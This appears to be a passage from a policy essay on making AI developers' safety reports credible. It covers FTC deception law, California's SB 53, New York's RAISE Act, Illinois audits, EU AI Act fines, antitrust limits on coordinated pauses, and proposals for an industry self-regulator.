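Breaking the accord isn't illegal, but falsely claiming to have kept it may be. The law can therefore make developers' claims of compliance more believable. Lying used to carry no penalty, but now the expected penalty is the chance that someone proves the claim false multiplied by the size of the penalty.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company did not mean to mislead them. The FTC has already used this power to enforce voluntary promises. Under Safe Harbor and its successor, Privacy Shield, two voluntary schemes for transferring personal data from Europe, American companies declared that they followed a set of privacy principles. The FTC brought dozens of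 cases against companies that falsely claimed to be members. It could also act against an AI developer that falsely told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls.

Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands, each more than 50 pages long, covering safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Curi's source said that the FTC also plans to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations.

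Investigators who have both the marketing and the internal records can compare what a developer told customers with what its staff told one another. This can expose an omitted test, which a signature or published log can't do. The inquiry hasn't established that either company deceived anyone. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users about the safety of its chatbot, but that lawsuit hasn't established deception either.

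The FTC's power easily covers a false safety claim in an advertisement, but it fits other self-reports less well. A wrong score on a biological weapons test, deep in a system card, may not affect whether anyone buys a subscription, and a false report sent privately to rival signatories may never reach a consumer. Criminal law covers part of this gap. Knowingly lying to the federal government about a matter within its jurisdiction is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the speaker volunteered the statement. A signatory would therefore take a bigger risk by lying to the White House task force than by lying to its rivals.

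The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim. It can get an order that forbids further deception, and breaking that order costs more than $50,000 per violation. An AI developer may therefore pay little for a first false claim but far more for one made after such an order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier order on privacy.

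Punishing false statements rewards vagueness. An investigator can disprove "our model solved 0 of 20 dangerous tasks" but not "we take safety extremely seriously". If developers are free to say nothing, a stricter law against lying may lead them to say less. Some states therefore also require them to publish.

### California's compulsory reports

*United States*, an overview of the new rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, contrasts the federal government's preference for voluntary safeguards with the binding laws of several states. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed compulsory audits and tests before release, but Congress hasn't passed any of these proposals.

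California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of those risks, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days.

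This sets a deadline, which the 2023 and Seoul promises lacked. Developers have to publish the report by the time they release the model, so Google could no longer release a model in March and its card in April. Releasing a model without a card, as happened with Grok 4.5 in July 2026, risks a penalty unless the developer has published the same information elsewhere.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether the developer is following its framework. The word "misleading" matters because a developer that reports 0 successes in 20 attempts and hides another run with four successes has said nothing false, but a court might well find the report misleading. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It would probably not apply to a developer that honestly reported weak tests, so it does more to make reports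 accurate and complete than to make the tests valid.

The developer also writes its own framework, so it can comply with the law by promising a single easy test and running it, but would break the law if it promised three serious tests and ran only two. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation but must first learn of the violation, and nobody from the state routinely repeats the tests or inspects the records.

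### Employees who report

An employee is the person most likely to tell the attorney general that a report is false. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. According to Tam, Connecticut has adopted a narrower law built around similar protections.

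California protects employees who report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem, but it does not list outside evaluators. An employee who tells METR about an unreported test may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general, even if METR is working on site and would understand the problem much faster.

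OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October, and what they said is in dispute. Whoever is right, SB 53 wouldn't clearly protect conversations with outside safety organisations. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list of people employees may safely tell. Developers would reasonably want a limit, so that an employee couldn't use a safety concern as an excuse to give away unrelated trade secrets.

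### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish frameworks and forbids false statements about them. Its deadline for reporting a safety incident is shorter, at 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

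Illinois's law, SB 315, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028. Auditors will examine a developer's records even if no employee has complained. But a compliance audit checks only whether the developer met its obligations, so a developer with a modest framework can pass easily. If Illinois developers choose and pay their own auditors, the experience in Gujarat suggests that some of the reports will be too favorable.

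### A fine earned in ten minutes

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built and tested them, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Meta declined to sign the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, but the Act still binds the company. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

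Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose the same fine for incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information, so its power covers reports that customers never see.

The size of a developer makes a large difference to what these penalties mean. Take a developer with revenue of $52 billion a year, or $1 billion a week:

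| Law | Maximum penalty | Time the developer needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 10 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 30 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of turnover, here $1.56 billion | 11 days |

Suppose an honest report would delay a launch by a month and cost this developer $100 million in profit. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter a false report even if detection were certain, unless the state could count the report as more than 100 violations. The maximum EU fine would deter a false report if the developer thought it had at least a 6.4 percent chance of having to pay. But the actual fine could be lower, and if the developer expected a tenth of the maximum, that chance would have to be at least 64 percent.

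Laws with small fines can still deter false reports, because a finding that a developer lied could lose it customers, bring lawsuits from investors, and make regulators suspicious of its next report. State investigators can also find documents that lead to larger cases elsewhere. These risks probably deter the biggest developers more than the fines in California and New York do.

### Why competition law distrusts shared reports

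Laws like these help the public and governments. The signatories of a voluntary agreement also want to check one another, and the law can make that harder.

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. A pact to stop developing or releasing models could look like one of these. Safety may not be a defence. In the 1970s the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

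Felstead points out that the terms that make a pause work would also prove an illegal agreement. These terms include firm commitments, a duty to notify the others, verification, and consequences for cheating. A vague statement that everyone should slow down is legally much safer, but nobody can verify compliance with it.

Even vague statements can lead to a lawsuit. On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they claim the companies' leaders formed an illegal pact when they publicly agreed with Amodei, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

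The case looks weak on those facts, because praising an essay isn't obviously a commitment to do anything. But weak cases can still take years, and a company that loses one pays three times the damages. Felstead thinks this risk is enough to discourage cooperation that a court might eventually allow.

Exchanging test results can harm competition even without a pact. Suppose one developer tells another that its new model failed a biological weapons test and needs two more months of work on safeguards. The second developer now knows that its rival won't launch for two months, so it can postpone its own upgrade or keep its prices up, at customers' expense. Competition authorities also remember that exchanges of information between rivals helped the lysine and citric acid cartels.

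The antitrust risk depends on what companies share. US authorities said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same reasoning could cover model flaws, incident reports and defences. Discussing capabilities, training investment and release dates is riskier, but signatories would need this information to check whether a rival was keeping a promise to slow down. European law may be stricter still, since Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that an exchange of information can be enough for a case there, even without a formal agreement.

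### Waivers and go-betweens

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman replied that developers didn't need to wait for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that some companies have since approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

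The request for an antitrust exemption has found little support. Mondaq quotes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out smaller ones. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most members of a panel of competition experts opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they describe.

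Guidance would only partly reassure developers, because it binds the agencies that issue it but not private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. The White House's support for the accord doesn't bind them either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that encouragement from federal officials didn't excuse oil companies that had fixed prices, because Congress hadn't authorised it. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. If a statute ordered developers to stop at a certain level of danger, those that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

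The other main proposal is a neutral intermediary. In the version Felstead describes, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and tells developers when to pause. This is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court might treat the arrangement as the same restraint with an auditor added.

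Competition authorities know that intermediaries can serve cartels, as one did for the plasterboard producers. More recently, according to Mayer Brown, the UK's competition authority began investigating whether major hotel chains shared information through a common data provider. Two US appeals courts, in cases about price-setting software used by several competitors, also asked whether the software pooled the competitors' private information.

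An intermediary would probably attract the least suspicion if it tested each developer separately, kept unreleased scores and launch dates confidential, and told the public, including customers and the other signatories, whether each developer had run the tests it promised. However, developers couldn't compare one another's results, and an intermediary that decided when everyone should pause would still need legal protection.

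### A self-regulator for AI developers

Such an intermediary could grow into a permanent body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one that would test advanced models before release. The idea comes from an essay that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, published in July. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

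A shared body could assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, as in Gujarat, and keep a register of every test. One expert on the Chamber of Commerce panel thought a standards organisation might be able to address safety within existing competition law.

However, pooling the money doesn't make the body independent of the industry as a whole. If three or four companies supply most of the funds and experts, the body has little reason to adopt a test that all their models would fail. FINRA deals with this partly by giving outsiders a majority on its board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve its rules. Elon Musk has suggested letting rivals test one another's models. Rivals would have a strong motive to find faults, but they would also get an early look at each other's products, and two of them could trade lenient reviews.

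Outsiders also worry that the largest developers would write standards that suit themselves. Even a standard written in good faith can favor them. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $52 billion, but 20 percent for a start-up that earns $100 million. It is worse when companies use a standard to shut out competitors on purpose. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit said that plastic conduit was a fire hazard and packed a fire safety association's meeting with their own supporters to keep it out of the association's code. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable under competition law.

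These objections concern the body's design more than whether it should exist. The body could exempt small developers, as California exempts them from its main duties, though a small company that trained a very dangerous model would still need testing. It could also publish its reasons for each standard and let smaller companies and outside researchers vote.

Enforcement is the bigger difference from FINRA. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators can't change companies' behaviour alone, and that fixing what they find must also be mandatory. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require the largest developers to accept embedded evaluators, but it isn't law. FINRA can make its members fix problems because US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so a firm it expels loses its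 business. A developer expelled from a voluntary AI body could keep selling its models.
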